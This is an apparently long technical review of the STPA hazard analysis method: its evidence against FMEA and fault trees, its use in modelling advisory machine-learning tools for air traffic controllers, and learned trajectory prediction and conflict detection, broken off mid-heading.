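A fair test of STPA needs analysts who do not know the outcome and people who have no stake in the result. The comparison on the in-trail procedure was done by people who had a stake. Fair tests can check the handbook's claim that STPA finds all the causes that older methods find and many more, at lower cost.

### A classroom experiment

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with fault trees and with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which an analyst lists the ways each component could fail and works out what would follow. They randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, 16 of them on master's courses, into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes,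 and TCAS. Across the groups, each method was used once on each system, so an easy system could not favour one method. For each task, the students had two hours of training, then two hours to analyse the system and agree on a list of safety requirements for its software.

| Method | Share of all requirements reported (average) | Share of requirement types covered (average) | Time taken (average) |
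|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced more requirements and took longer, and both differences were statistically significant. It took 23% longer than FMEA but produced 36% more requirements, so it yielded slightly more requirements per hour. The STPA groups came close to the two-hour limit and might have found more with more time. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

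The measurements are weaker than the percentages make them look. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measurement "recall", which normally means the share of the right answers found, but they had no list of right answers. They divided the number of requirements from each method by the total from all three. The three averages add up to 100%, so either no two methods ever produced the same requirement or shared requirements were counted more than once. In practice this measures how many requirements a group listed, so a group that split one requirement into three would have scored higher. It cannot show whether STPA found everything that the fault trees found.

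The lists may also have been very short. Totals across the three systems of 18 requirements for STPA, 13 for FMEA and 9 for fault trees would reproduce every published average and spread, but so would multiples of those numbers. Each group handed in one list per task, so the comparison depends on nine lists.

The second measure, coverage, may favour STPA. The experimenters sorted requirements into types using a NASA guidebook and Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which is close to what STPA tells analysts to look for. They did not report checking whether the requirements were correct or necessary.

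They acknowledge that students may not represent professionals. One advantage of testing students is that experience gave the older methods little help, since only five of them had any background in safety analysis. But beginners depend heavily on a method's prompts, whereas an engineer who has done FMEA for 20 years remembers many failures that aren't on any worksheet. The gap between methods could therefore be smaller among experts. It could also be larger on a system with many people in it if STPA is better at finding human or organisational causes, which the experiment did not test because the students looked only for software requirements.

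### Two analysts and one car

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) got a much more even result in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. They point out that people involved in developing STPA had produced the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. One of Sulaman's team had already applied STPA to a car's forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not react. A second team member, with 20 years' industry experience, applied FMEA to the same documents without seeing the STPA results.

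STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21, though many of these are unsafe control actions or causes by the STPA handbook's definitions. Thirteen were on both lists, nine were found only by STPA, and eight only by FMEA. The team estimated afterwards that the two analyses took about the same time. Both methods found software errors, although some of STPA's supporters had said FMEA could not.

STPA described causes, such as late messages, in more detail, and FMEA found no component interaction problems that STPA had missed. However, one of the hazards STPA missed was a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which the FMEA analyst had given the joint highest risk score on the list. This is surprising because STPA is supposed to be good at finding problems in handovers between automation and people.

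With one analyst per method, nobody can separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. Two engineers who both used FMEA might also have agreed on only 13 items. A later paper, *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, concludes that STPA is a better choice than functional hazard analysis, in which analysts start from what a system is meant to do and work out what happens if it fails to do it.

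### Regulators try the method

For the FAA's 2024 evaluation, about 20 specialists from the FAA, EASA, Brazil's aviation authority ANAC, ICAO and NASA learned STPA through technical meetings and workshops, then used it in projects on real systems that had already been through the standard safety assessments. Afterwards, the organisers revealed problems that had appeared in operation. The participants had found safety-critical flaws that professional teams using standard methods had overlooked.

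This is an impressive result for newcomers, but the test could not have favored the older methods, because it used flaws that first appeared in operation, which the earlier assessments had either missed or failed to prevent. A two-way test would also count the dangers that the standard assessments had caught and check how many of them the STPA users missed. The evaluation gives no such count, and it does not list the flaws or how many participants found each one.

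Most of the other findings are opinions from surveys. On every question, more than two-thirds of respondents agreed. All participants reported that STPA was a stronger way to identify and document assumptions about people and automation. Most believed it would catch the automation and human factors problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current methods, but those problems were already well known by then. The lead author, John Thomas, also co-wrote the STPA handbook. More than 80% of the participants had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment, and the FAA offices that took part deal with aircraft, not air traffic control.

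The specialists described the required methods as a heavy burden on industry, and said their own agencies' resources were not growing while the technology became more complex. They had no clear guidance on when to accept a new method or reject an old one. FAA staff did not have enough experience with STPA, or specific enough criteria, to review a company's STPA-based submission. Companies also have little reason to tell regulators about dangers that only a new method reveals, because doing so could delay certification. Some of the most useful evidence on STPA may therefore never be published.

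Participants recommended official guidance, training for the people who review safety assessments, and pilot programmes in which companies would use STPA openly with the authorities. Some wanted regulators to require an analysis of losses that can happen without any failure, and one suggestion was to start mandating STPA results. None of these recommendations is an official agency position. About 70 FAA staff had given similarly favourable opinions after earlier classes, though one comment was "Not sure how an oversight org would use directly".

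### Separate teams on the same system

The FAA evaluation summarises some comparisons of the kind that Harkleroad and colleagues had wanted. In one that Thomas presented in 2020, separate teams of professionals applied STPA, fault trees and FMEA to a cooling system without knowing about its later accidents. Only STPA identified the design flaws behind those accidents. In another, from 2017, separate teams analysed an unmanned aircraft that automatically detects and avoids other aircraft. Functional hazard analysis did not cover the categories that contained about 45% of the dangerous coordination scenarios, and it missed 55% of the scenarios in the remaining categories, so it found only about a quarter of the total. But the benchmark consisted largely of what STPA had found, so the comparison could show little of what STPA had missed.

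The most persuasive case concerns an engine control system at Rolls-Royce. Analysts applied STPA to it in 2014, after it had passed the standard reviews and two years of flight tests. They found a catastrophic scenario in which one cause could defeat several protections, along with 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour. Other aircraft later received systems with the same purpose, developed without STPA. Twice, such a system unexpectedly shut down both engines in the way the analysis had described years earlier.

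Here the analysis came before the events, so hindsight cannot explain the match. However, the account comes largely from a talk Thomas gave at the annual STPA workshop, where people are more likely to present a successful prediction than scenarios that never happened.

### Lists too long to use

The long, unranked lists that Lincoln Laboratory's reviewers criticised also occur outside interval management. Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements*, write that a complex system can yield up to a few thousand requirements. Their analysis of electric aircraft that take off vertically produced 432, even though they wrote requirements only for the unsafe control actions in the two highest priority classes.

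Part of the problem is repetition. When the team merged duplicates, 202 requirements remained, each still linked to the causes and unsafe control actions behind it. The other remedy is to add a ranking, which the same group did in El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues (2025), *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA*. It ranked 110 of 318 unsafe control actions as high priority, using three inputs:

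- the severity of the worst loss, from 1 to 20;
- the influence of whoever gives the command, from 1 for the pilot to 6 for the regulator in the published example;
- experts' scores for matters such as how hard the action is to detect and how many organisations it affects.

The group multiplies severity by influence before applying the experts' scores. A pilot's action that could kill everyone on board gets 20 × 1 = 20, while a regulator's action that could cause minor injuries gets 10 × 6 = 60. This weighting may suit a regulator deciding which rules to write, because its mistakes affect every operator. It would be a poor guide for someone designing a cockpit or an air traffic controller's display.

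To make the ranking less subjective, the group varies each expert score at random by up to 10%, repeats this 1,000 times and checks whether the order changes. But most scores run from 1 to 3, so two experts who disagree would differ by a whole point, while the simulation changes a score of 2 by at most 0.2. It tests whether small errors would change the ranking, but it cannot correct a mistake that all the experts share.

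Chen and colleagues then rank the requirements. The type of remedy counts for 40% of the score (designing out a cause scores highest and training lowest), a gap in existing regulations for 30%, and cost and time for 15% each. They combine this score with the priority of the unsafe control action.

These methods address the complaint that nobody can rank STPA's results. They also reintroduce the kind of expert estimate that STPA's developers criticised in DO-312, although they use it to set priorities rather than to judge whether the system is safe enough. Ranking early can also leave errors in these estimates undetected. The electric aircraft team set aside the lower-priority unsafe control actions before looking for their causes, so it would not have found out if one of them was easier to trigger than the experts had assumed.

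### Results that depend on the analyst

In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) tested whether people who repeat an analysis get the same result (reliability) and how well their results match a reference (validity). They compared STPA with two other methods that treat people and technology as one system. The scoring used signal detection theory, which counts false alarms as well as correct answers, so a longer list of risks does not automatically score higher. STPA identified the most risks, but its reliability and validity were only weak to moderate and did not differ significantly from those of the other two methods.

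That last finding suggests that the weakness is not unique to STPA, though the study did not include fault trees or FMEA. One reply is that nobody should do a hazard analysis alone. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* gives this some support. It tested Net-HARMS, another of the methods that Hulme and colleagues tested, and found that individuals' results matched an expert analysis poorly but that pooling them improved the match significantly. Pooling would probably help STPA as well, because different people miss different things, but it multiplies the hours and makes the list longer.

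Supporters also reply that STPA is consistent when analysts are properly trained. According to the FAA evaluation, the Spanish aerospace institute INTA and others tested this on the Rolls-Royce system, and trained practitioners consistently found its known flaws. This is good evidence that STPA can lead different people to the same important problem. It does not show that they would agree on the full list of problems, which a regulator would need before treating a finished STPA as complete.

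The evaluation also recommends a team from several disciplines and an expert facilitator, a role that typically requires years of leading large STPA projects. This advice is sensible but hard to reconcile with the claim of low cost. Of the companies quoted in the evaluation, BAE found that STPA did not require extensive training, while L3Harris found it difficult to train people effectively without expert instructors.

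### Does STPA find more?

The handbook's claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find is wrong as a general rule, because FMEA found eight hazards in the car that STPA had missed. The claim that it finds "many more" has better support from the Rolls-Royce case and the regulators' projects, particularly for dangers that arise when nothing breaks and software and people behave as designed. How many more is unclear. The Stuttgart students' lists were about a third longer with STPA than with FMEA, while the lists from the car analyses differed in length by a single item.

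The evidence on how long STPA takes is contradictory. STPA took the students longer, and it took Sulaman and colleagues about the same time as FMEA, but L3Harris reported finding relevant hazards six times as fast with STPA as with standard techniques. Some of the difference may come from how much of the older analysis a company still has to do, since regulators continue to ask for probabilities that STPA does not supply.

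The car study also allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both methods missed. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same calculation for the two hazard lists gives 22 × 21 ÷ 13, or about 36 hazards. The analysts found 30 between them, so both methods would have missed about six. The true number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find, and obvious ones tend to appear on both lists. Using both methods would have given a safety team eight or nine more hazards than using either one alone, which supports combining them more strongly than it supports replacing FMEA with STPA.

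## Modelling a learned tool that only gives advice

Nobody appears to have published a full STPA of a learned tool for air traffic controllers. The closest precedent is the 2013 analysis of interval management, in which software advised a controller on speeds, but that analysis did not consider learned software.

In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with machine learning. Road vehicles are the most common subject, followed by ships and robots, and none of the listed subjects is an air traffic control tool. They searched titles and abstracts for a few fixed terms, so they could have missed a paper that used "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine learning". The 2024 EuroSTAMP workshop volume has a session on air traffic control, but the volume's AI papers cover other subjects, such as airport security and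 mixed squadrons of people and AI.

Researchers who assess learned tools for air traffic control have used methods other than STPA. *Ensuring Safety for Artificial-Intelligence-Based Automatic Speech Recognition in Air Traffic Control Environment* identifies eight functional hazards of software that recognises spoken clearances. Stroeve and colleagues' toolbox for AI-based systems omits STPA but includes FMEA and HAZOP, in which experts ask how each part of a system could deviate from its purpose. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Bow-Tie Analysis and Alternative Risk Assessment Frameworks* (2025) names STPA as a candidate for air traffic control automation, but the project's tools were not mature enough for its members to complete a risk assessment by any method.

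*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes an STPA of a large unmanned aircraft, done before its flight tests. The aircraft's learned agents compute its actions directly instead of giving advice. Outside aviation, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) proposes using STPA on the most capable general-purpose models, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses it to study how people could lose control of AI. *Improving System Safety in Aviation* (Okamura, Lavesson and Gorschek) instead uses AI models to help carry out an STPA.

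### Is advice harmless?

The gap may exist partly because people believe that advice needs no hazard analysis of its own. An air traffic controller can reject a suggestion, so a bad one seems to waste only a moment's attention. This argument assumes that the controller has the authority to reject the advice, has enough time and information to recognise that it is bad, and will be in a safe situation after rejecting it.

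The premise about authority holds formally, since EASA lists the user's authority as "full" for every tool that only advises, but in practice authority also depends on what happens to the people who exercise it. Stroeve and colleagues warn that advanced automation can make staff unsure who is liable after an incident. They want legal arguments that would protect someone who made a reasonable judgement about whether to follow AI advice. Without that protection, an air traffic controller who rejects a suggestion and then loses separation has to explain why, while one who followed a bad suggestion can cite the tool's advice. Controllers who are in doubt might well accept the suggestion for that reason.

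An employer can also require staff to use a tool that only gives advice. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) studies an alarm that predicts sepsis in premature babies. The doctor makes the final decision, but if a hospital requires its doctors to use the alarm, the alarm constrains what they do.

The premise about time and information is weaker. Air traffic controllers in European trials of a learned conflict-resolution tool were willing to use it but reluctant to accept every solution without first inspecting it, according to *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. Their caution is healthy, but inspection takes time, and the tool is most attractive when heavy traffic leaves controllers little of it.

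The air traffic controller may also lack the means to check the advice. Stroeve and colleagues cite an "irony of AI" described by the human factors researcher Endsley, in which AI becomes more obscure as it becomes more intelligent, and people find it harder to judge its limits and when to use it. When the consequences of advice are visible on the screen, checking it can still be easy. A proposed heading, for example, can be much easier to check than to find, because the controller only has to look along one path for other traffic. The controller cannot do the same for a landing order that depends on predicted arrival times, or for a tool that has weighed a wind forecast the controller has never seen.

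A controller who spends months approving suggestions also gets less practice at solving the problem alone. The SafeTeam Consortium notes that moving from active control to passive oversight affects situational awareness and response time.

When a controller rejects the tool's advice, the safety of the resulting situation depends on what the aircraft were already doing. If the advice was meant to solve a conflict, the conflict remains and there is less time to solve it, as when a trajectory request is refused. Rejection can also cause problems later if the tool does not register it and bases its next suggestion on a turn that no aircraft made.

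The argument also applies only to advice that the tool gives, because nobody can reject a warning that never appeared. The interval management analysis had already listed the belief that no advisory means no action is needed.

So the claim that advice is harmless is true of some tools. A short cut suggested 20 minutes ahead for an aircraft already on a safe path comes close to meeting all three premises, while a heading suggested two minutes before a loss of separation meets perhaps one of them.

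### Three ways to draw the tool

If advice can contribute to a hazard, the analyst has to include it in the control structure. STPA represents relationships as commands and feedback, and advice is not quite either. Rismani and colleagues list this among the method's limits, because influence and joint decisions are hard to represent in a control structure diagram.

One option is to draw the tool as feedback, beside the radar display and the other sources that shape the air traffic controller's process model. This suits software that provides information without proposing actions. CORDIS's *Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows* describes one such tool, which warns that an approaching aircraft may break off its landing. The warning is a probability, and the air traffic controller decides how to respond.

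In this drawing, the analyst applies the four categories of unsafe control only to the clearance. Errors in the tool come up in the final step, as causes of a false belief. The analyst is likely to notice when the radar picture could contradict the tool, because both inform the same belief. But the analyst is not prompted to search systematically for ways the tool's output could itself be unsafe, so a warning that is correct but late is easy to overlook. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) remedies this by counting unsafe feedback as an unsafe control action and applying the four categories to it as well.

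The analyst can also draw the tool as a controlling element above the air traffic controller, with the advice as its control action. The tool then has its own process model, and the analyst has to work out what keeps that model up to date, including whether the software receives the clearances that the air traffic controller speaks over the radio and whether it registers if anyone followed its last suggestion. Rismani and colleagues chose between these two drawings for a sepsis alarm by treating it as feedback if the doctor could choose whether to use it, and as a control action if the doctor had to use it.

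The drawback of this drawing is that it places a person below the software, as the thing the software controls. Following the software's advice then looks normal and rejecting it looks like a malfunction, although the whole design relies on the person's ability to reject advice for protection.

Proposals that take effect unless someone objects need their own diagram. For example, the sequencing tool tested for Alicante airport leaves its new order on the display if nobody reacts within ten seconds. Here the air traffic controller's command is "reject", and it can be missing, mistaken or late. The diagram also shows that silence is ambiguous, because it can mean that the air traffic controller agreed or that nobody was looking. The same diagram would be misleading for a suggested turn, which does nothing until someone speaks to the pilot.

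| How the analyst draws the tool | Hazards that stand out | Hazards that are easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback to the air traffic controller | False beliefs; disagreement between the tool and other sources | Advice that is correct but late; clearances that never reach the tool |
| Controlling element whose command is the advice | Wrong, missing, late or outdated advice; gaps in what the tool receives | Good reasons for rejecting advice; a gradual loss of the habit of checking |
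| Proposal that stands unless rejected | Late rejection; silence taken for agreement | Proposals that the tool should have made but did not; the pull of advice on someone who does act |

The analyst can best choose between the drawings by asking what happens when the person does nothing. If the tool's proposal takes effect anyway, the analyst needs the drawing with "reject" as a command. If nothing happens, the other two drawings remain, and both are worth using for a tool that proposes actions. Drawing the tool as a controlling element produces a fuller list of bad advice, while drawing it as feedback better explains why a person would follow or ignore the advice. Using both adds only modest work because the rest of the control structure stays the same.

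### An illustration: "turn left 20 degrees"

The following example uses invented numbers and does not analyse a real tool. Aircraft A is flying north and aircraft B is flying east, both at 480 knots and at the same level. B will reach the point where their paths cross 30 seconds before A. If nobody acts, they will pass 2.8 nautical miles apart, which is less than the separation minimum of 5 nautical miles.

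Four minutes before A is due at the crossing point, the tool suggests "turn left 20 degrees". Assuming an instantaneous turn, A would then pass behind B at a distance of about 10 miles. This distance shrinks the later A turns, and is exactly 5 miles if the turn starts 83 seconds before the crossing. The air traffic controller therefore has a little over two and a half minutes to notice the suggestion, check it, instruct the crew and hear the readback. If the suggestion had appeared two minutes before the crossing, the controller would have had only 37 seconds.

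With the tool drawn as a controlling element, there are two commands to examine.

| Type of unsafe control action | The tool's advice to turn A | The air traffic controller's clearance to turn A |
|---|---|---|
| Given when it should not be | The tool suggests the turn although B is about to turn right | The air traffic controller issues the turn although a third aircraft is close on A's left |
| Not given when needed | The tool suggests nothing, and the air traffic controller is relying on it | The air traffic controller neither turns A nor solves the conflict in another way |
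| Too early, too late or out of order | The suggestion appears one minute before the crossing, when the turn gives only 4.3 miles | The air traffic controller turns A after already turning B to solve the same conflict |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The suggestion disappears before anyone reads it, or stays on the screen after the turn has stopped working | The air traffic controller sends A back to its old heading after 30 seconds, which gives only 4 miles, or leaves A on the new heading until it enters a military area |

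The entries on B's turn show how two good decisions can be unsafe together. Suppose B turns right by 30 degrees four minutes before the crossing. This alone takes B about 8 miles behind A, which removes the conflict. But if A also turns left by 20 degrees at that moment, each aircraft heads for the space behind the other, and they pass less than a mile apart.

A loss scenario has to explain why the tool would suggest the turn anyway. The tool's process model must have B flying straight on, perhaps because the air traffic controller has just told B's crew to turn without entering the new heading in the system. The interval management analysts found the same weakness in software that kept computing speeds for a path the aircraft had left, so this can happen without machine learning.

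A learned model can make the same false prediction in other ways. Suppose it predicts B's path from last year's flights, and planners have since moved the route so that aircraft now turn at this point. The tool correctly applies what it learned, but its prediction is wrong because its training data is out of date.

The training data can also lack the reasons for controllers' actions. Suppose a model is trained on past clearances from a sector where controllers often turned aircraft left because they had learned by telephone that a military area was inactive. The recordings contain the turns but not the calls, so the tool could suggest the same turn when the area is active. Testing the tool against the recorded clearances would not reveal this problem, because its suggestions would agree well with what the controllers did.

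Even when the tool's advice and the controller's clearance are both correct, the crew may not receive the clearance correctly. If A's crew mishears the instruction and turns right two minutes before the crossing, the two aircraft pass about 0.7 miles apart, much closer than if the controller had given no instruction.

### Why someone ignores good advice

Suppose the tool makes a correct and timely suggestion, and the air traffic controller does not act on it. If the analyst has drawn the tool as a controlling element, the ignored suggestion is a command that nobody carried out, and the analyst will probably think of a louder alert or a rule that requires a response.

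If the analyst draws the tool as feedback, the same event is correct information that a person misread or dismissed, and the analyst has to find out why. This is usually more useful because ignoring a suggestion is often reasonable. For example, an air traffic controller who climbs aircraft A instead of turning it has also solved the conflict.

Standard STPA gives limited help with that "why". France (2017) developed an extension at MIT to explain why unsafe behaviour can seem appropriate to the person at the time. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, demonstrated it on the pilots of Air France flight 447, which stalled and fell into the Atlantic in 2009. The extension divides the human part of a loss scenario into three questions, which can be applied to the ignored turn:

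- How did the person choose what to do? The air traffic controller may have planned to climb A, because the crew had asked for a higher level anyway, and then had to answer a telephone call.
- What did the person believe? The belief may concern the traffic ("B has already turned") or the tool's behaviour ("it always suggests turns earlier than necessary").
- Where did the belief come from? It may come from a run of needless alerts, from training on an older version of the tool, or from a colleague's opinion of it.

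In *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft*, Stoll (2020) tried the extension on the aircraft's safety pilot. He started with a general table of what the pilot might believe about the system, then looked for the false beliefs that could lead to each unsafe control action. For an air traffic controller, the table would need rows for the tool as well as the aircraft, such as which traffic the tool takes into account, how old its data is and what it means when the tool shows nothing.

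The same questions explain why a controller accepts bad advice. In the case where both aircraft turn, the controller has just turned B and may believe the tool's suggestion accounts for the turn. More training might correct that belief for a while. A better remedy is to show the assumption with the suggestion, for example "turn A left 20 degrees (B continuing east)". A controller who turned B ten seconds ago has a good chance of spotting the mistake at a glance. This would not help with the military area, where the tool has no assumption to show because the recordings contained nothing about the telephone calls.

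France also used the method to compare four versions of an automated parking system with different levels of automation. Before building anything, designers of an air traffic tool could similarly compare one that only marks the conflict, one that suggests a heading, and one that also prepares a message to the crew that can be sent with a single click. The air traffic controller keeps full authority in all three. But a controller who sees only the conflict has to work out a solution and will probably notice the third aircraft on the way. With a message ready to send, the controller has to make a deliberate effort to look for it.

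The evidence for the extension is still thin. France and Thomas demonstrated their own method, and an accident whose outcome is already known is an easy test. The method can identify a belief that could lead to an unsafe clearance, but it would take interviews and simulator trials to establish how many air traffic controllers hold that belief.

### Training, updates and monitoring

The conflict between A and B is over in minutes. The developers and the air traffic control organisation control the tool itself through a slower, outer control loop. Their commands include choosing the training data, releasing a new version, limiting where people may use the tool and withdrawing it. Their feedback consists of test results, logs and reports from air traffic controllers, and it may take weeks or months to arrive. If the developers freeze the tool's model before approval, the tool can improve only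 through this loop.

Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers and found that only two had modelled the development process as well as the system in use. They propose an extended method, DeepSTPA, which models data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment as control loops. Their main example is a learned emergency brake for a car. One of its unsafe control actions is that a developer writes an incomplete reward function, the score that the model is trained to maximise. If the score leaves out a secondary goal, the trained model may brake at the wrong moment years later. An analyst who studied only the car on the road would find the bad command but not its origin.

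Qi and colleagues correctly state that the original STPA can find such actions only if the analyst models the development stages, which the method already allows. Rismani and colleagues applied its four steps to three AI systems, drawing nine control diagrams that covered development as well as use, and found that the steps needed only a few adaptations.

DeepSTPA also analyses the layers inside the model. In the brake's neural network, it counts a badly chosen filter size in one layer as an unsafe control action. This stretches the term, since a filter size is a design choice that could explain a bad command but is not itself a command. Analysing layers would also be no use for tools without them, such as the arrival-time predictor at Alicante, which uses decision trees.

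The evidence that DeepSTPA finds more hazards than ordinary STPA is a table in which its developers rate their own method as "comprehensive" and ordinary STPA as "partial". They give no count of hazards, and they took the ordinary STPA analysis from another team's study of emergency brakes. They also rate DeepSTPA as slower, more expensive and more difficult. For an advisory tool in air traffic control, analysing the control loops around development seems worth the effort, and analysing the network's layers can be left to machine learning engineers investigating a known fault.

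One unsafe control action that the sepsis study identified in the development loops was that the data team might select variables that already reflected a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. A model fitted to those variables could look accurate on old records but raise an alarm only after the doctor had begun to suspect sepsis.

Air traffic recordings can mislead a model in a similar way, because they show where aircraft went after controllers had intervened. If controllers had turned aircraft A in time on every previous occasion, the recordings would contain many crossings like this one and no loss of separation. A model that learned from the tracks alone, without the clearances, could wrongly classify such crossings as safe without intervention and suggest nothing.

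The four categories of unsafe control apply to the slower loop too. After planners move B's route, the developers might release a new version without testing it on the new route. They might fail to retrain or withdraw the model, or retrain it months after the change. They might also stop monitoring after the first quiet month. Several of these errors could happen because nobody told the developers about the new route. Rismani and colleagues found that missing feedback between teams was a common cause in all three of their cases, for instance where one group built a model from data that another group had collected earlier.

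Even complete logs can mislead developers. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 suggestions a month, 20 of them bad, and air traffic controllers accept all the good ones. In the first month they check carefully and reject 15 of the bad ones. A year later they trust the tool more and reject only 5. The tool has not changed, and controllers now accept 15 bad suggestions a month instead of 5. But the rejection rate has fallen from 1.5% to 0.5%, which a developer could easily take as a sign that the tool has improved. If the developers then retrain the model on accepted suggestions, those 15 bad ones a month enter the training data as examples of good advice.

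An analyst who applies STPA to this loop would find that the developers need to know how often the advice is bad, but cannot learn this from the rejection rate, because it depends on the air traffic controllers' vigilance as well as on the tool. Experts could instead review a random sample of accepted suggestions each month, with enough time to work out what each turn would have done.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) treats training, human oversight and government regulation as controlling elements that an analyst can add where a safety constraint is not adequately enforced. The paper's example is an automated warning system, added because pilots may be unreliable at checking distances. The analyst then repeats the STPA on the changed structure, which is necessary because each addition can fail in its own way. For example, a reviewer who sees only accepted suggestions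 will never find the conflicts for which the tool suggested nothing.

New versions also change what air traffic controllers need to believe about the tool. A controller who has learned that the old version overlooks the military area will check for it every time. If the new version handles the area correctly but is worse at predicting climbing aircraft, the controller is checking for a fault that no longer exists and has no reason, from experience with the old version, to look for the new one.

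## Learned conflict detection and trajectory prediction

A tool that suggests turning an aircraft to avoid a conflict must first predict the conflict. Some learned models forecast each aircraft's path, and conventional code then checks the paths for conflicts. Others predict conflicts directly from the aircraft's current positions. In both designs, an error can reach the air traffic controller as a warning that is missing, false, late or ends too soon.

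### Building a forecast

*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned predictor that the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and the British air traffic control company NATS built for a simulation of the airspace around London. They had records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, including each aircraft's position, height, heading and speed about every six seconds, its flight plan, and the clearances that controllers issued. They took wind conditions from weather data.

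The predictor starts from a physical model called BADA (Base of Aircraft Data), which EUROCONTROL maintains. BADA calculates how fast an aircraft climbs from its energy balance. Leaving out a correction for air temperature, the equation is

climb rate = (thrust − drag) × airspeed ÷ weight × the share of spare energy that goes into height instead of speed.

BADA has standard figures for each aircraft type, and the learned part corrects them. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) corrects thrust and airspeed for climbs, and drag and airspeed for descents. Engineers take many recorded descents of one aircraft type, reduce each to a few numbers, and fit a probability distribution to those numbers. Putting a random draw from the distribution through the energy equation gives one plausible descent. Many draws give a range of them, and the average correction gives a single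 most likely descent. The equation is kept so that the learned part doesn't produce a climb that no aircraft could fly.

*FlowATC* (Petit, Torun et al., 2026) predicts aircraft paths with a neural network instead of a physical model. The network was trained on position broadcasts collected around San Francisco over 12 days in April 2026. Given about two minutes of an aircraft's path, it generates possible versions of the next two minutes. It had no charts, flight plans or weather data, but its output reproduced the shape of a published departure route from San Francisco airport, because aircraft repeatedly fly that route.

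### What the data leave out

Neither kind of data includes the aircraft's weight. Air traffic controllers do not know an aircraft's mass or the performance settings its crew has chosen (Pepper, Thomas and Xuereb Conti, 2026, *Fast Surrogate Models for Adaptive Aircraft Trajectory Prediction in En route Airspace*). The energy equation implies that an aircraft 10% heavier than expected climbs about 9% more slowly, even if nothing else changes. If the forecast climb rate was 2,000 feet per minute, the aircraft is about 900 feet lower than predicted after five minutes, which is nearly the whole vertical separation minimum.

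One remedy is to learn from the climb itself. The software starts with many candidate models, each fitted to a past flight of the same type. After every radar update, it gives more weight to the candidates that predicted the new height and speed well, and gradually drops the others. Estimates of when a climb would end improved by 46%, and estimates of when a descent would end improved by 65%, compared with the best alternative tested. However, radar can't show how well an aircraft climbs until it is climbing, and a controller needs the forecast earlier, when deciding whether to clear the climb.

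The pilot's intentions are also hidden. A crew told to descend when ready may start immediately or three minutes later. Pepper, Keane and colleagues found that descent was the hardest phase of flight to model, mainly because procedures vary by airline and airspace.

The largest gap is the next clearance, which often doesn't exist yet when the tool makes its forecast. An aircraft approaching San Francisco may turn left or go straight on, depending on the runway and landing order that someone on the ground will choose. The forecasts in *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* (2026) assume that each aircraft continues under its last instruction, either following its planned route or holding its heading, but controllers in the sector studied often give shortcuts. *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Against Operator-Conditioned Weather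 Hazards* (2026) found that about 70% of its simulations predicted the real flight, and it attributes failures to tactical deviations from the filed plan.

*Integrating spoken instructions into flight trajectory prediction* (2023) proposes feeding the air traffic controller's spoken instructions into the predictor. This would help with clearances that the air traffic controller has spoken but not typed in, though not with those still undecided.

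### From two forecasts to a conflict

The simplest calculation assumes that both aircraft keep their present speed and direction. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) sets out this method. Let **d** be the position of one aircraft relative to the other, and **v** its relative velocity. Then

time to closest approach = −(**d** · **v**) ÷ |**v**|²

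and the distance at that time follows from Pythagoras. The software reports a conflict if this distance is less than the separation minimum and the aircraft will cross that limit within the look-ahead time. A similar check covers height.

In the earlier example, northbound aircraft A is 32 nautical miles from the point where its path crosses that of eastbound aircraft B, and B is 28 miles from that point. At 480 knots each, they are closest after 3 minutes 45 seconds, when they are 2.8 miles apart. They come within 5 miles of each other 22 seconds earlier, so the air traffic controller has 3 minutes 23 seconds before they lose separation.

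This calculation needs no flight plan or training data, but it misses a conflict that begins with a turn. One remedy is to repeat the check with the velocity the aircraft will have after the turn, if the software has that information.

A predictor that generates many possible paths for each aircraft can be used to estimate the probability of a conflict. Figuet, Krauth and Barry, in *Generative Short-Term Aircraft Trajectory Prediction with Conditional Flow Matching*, did this for a real loss of separation in which one aircraft descended through another's level. They generated 100 paths for each aircraft and checked all 10,000 pairs. The aircraft lost separation in 83% of the pairs and came close enough to count as a collision in 0.36%. The 95% confidence interval they give for the collision figure, 0.25% to 0.50%, is probably too narrow, because the standard formula treats the pairs as 10,000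 independent trials when they all reuse the same 200 paths.

### An illustration: 15 knots for ten minutes

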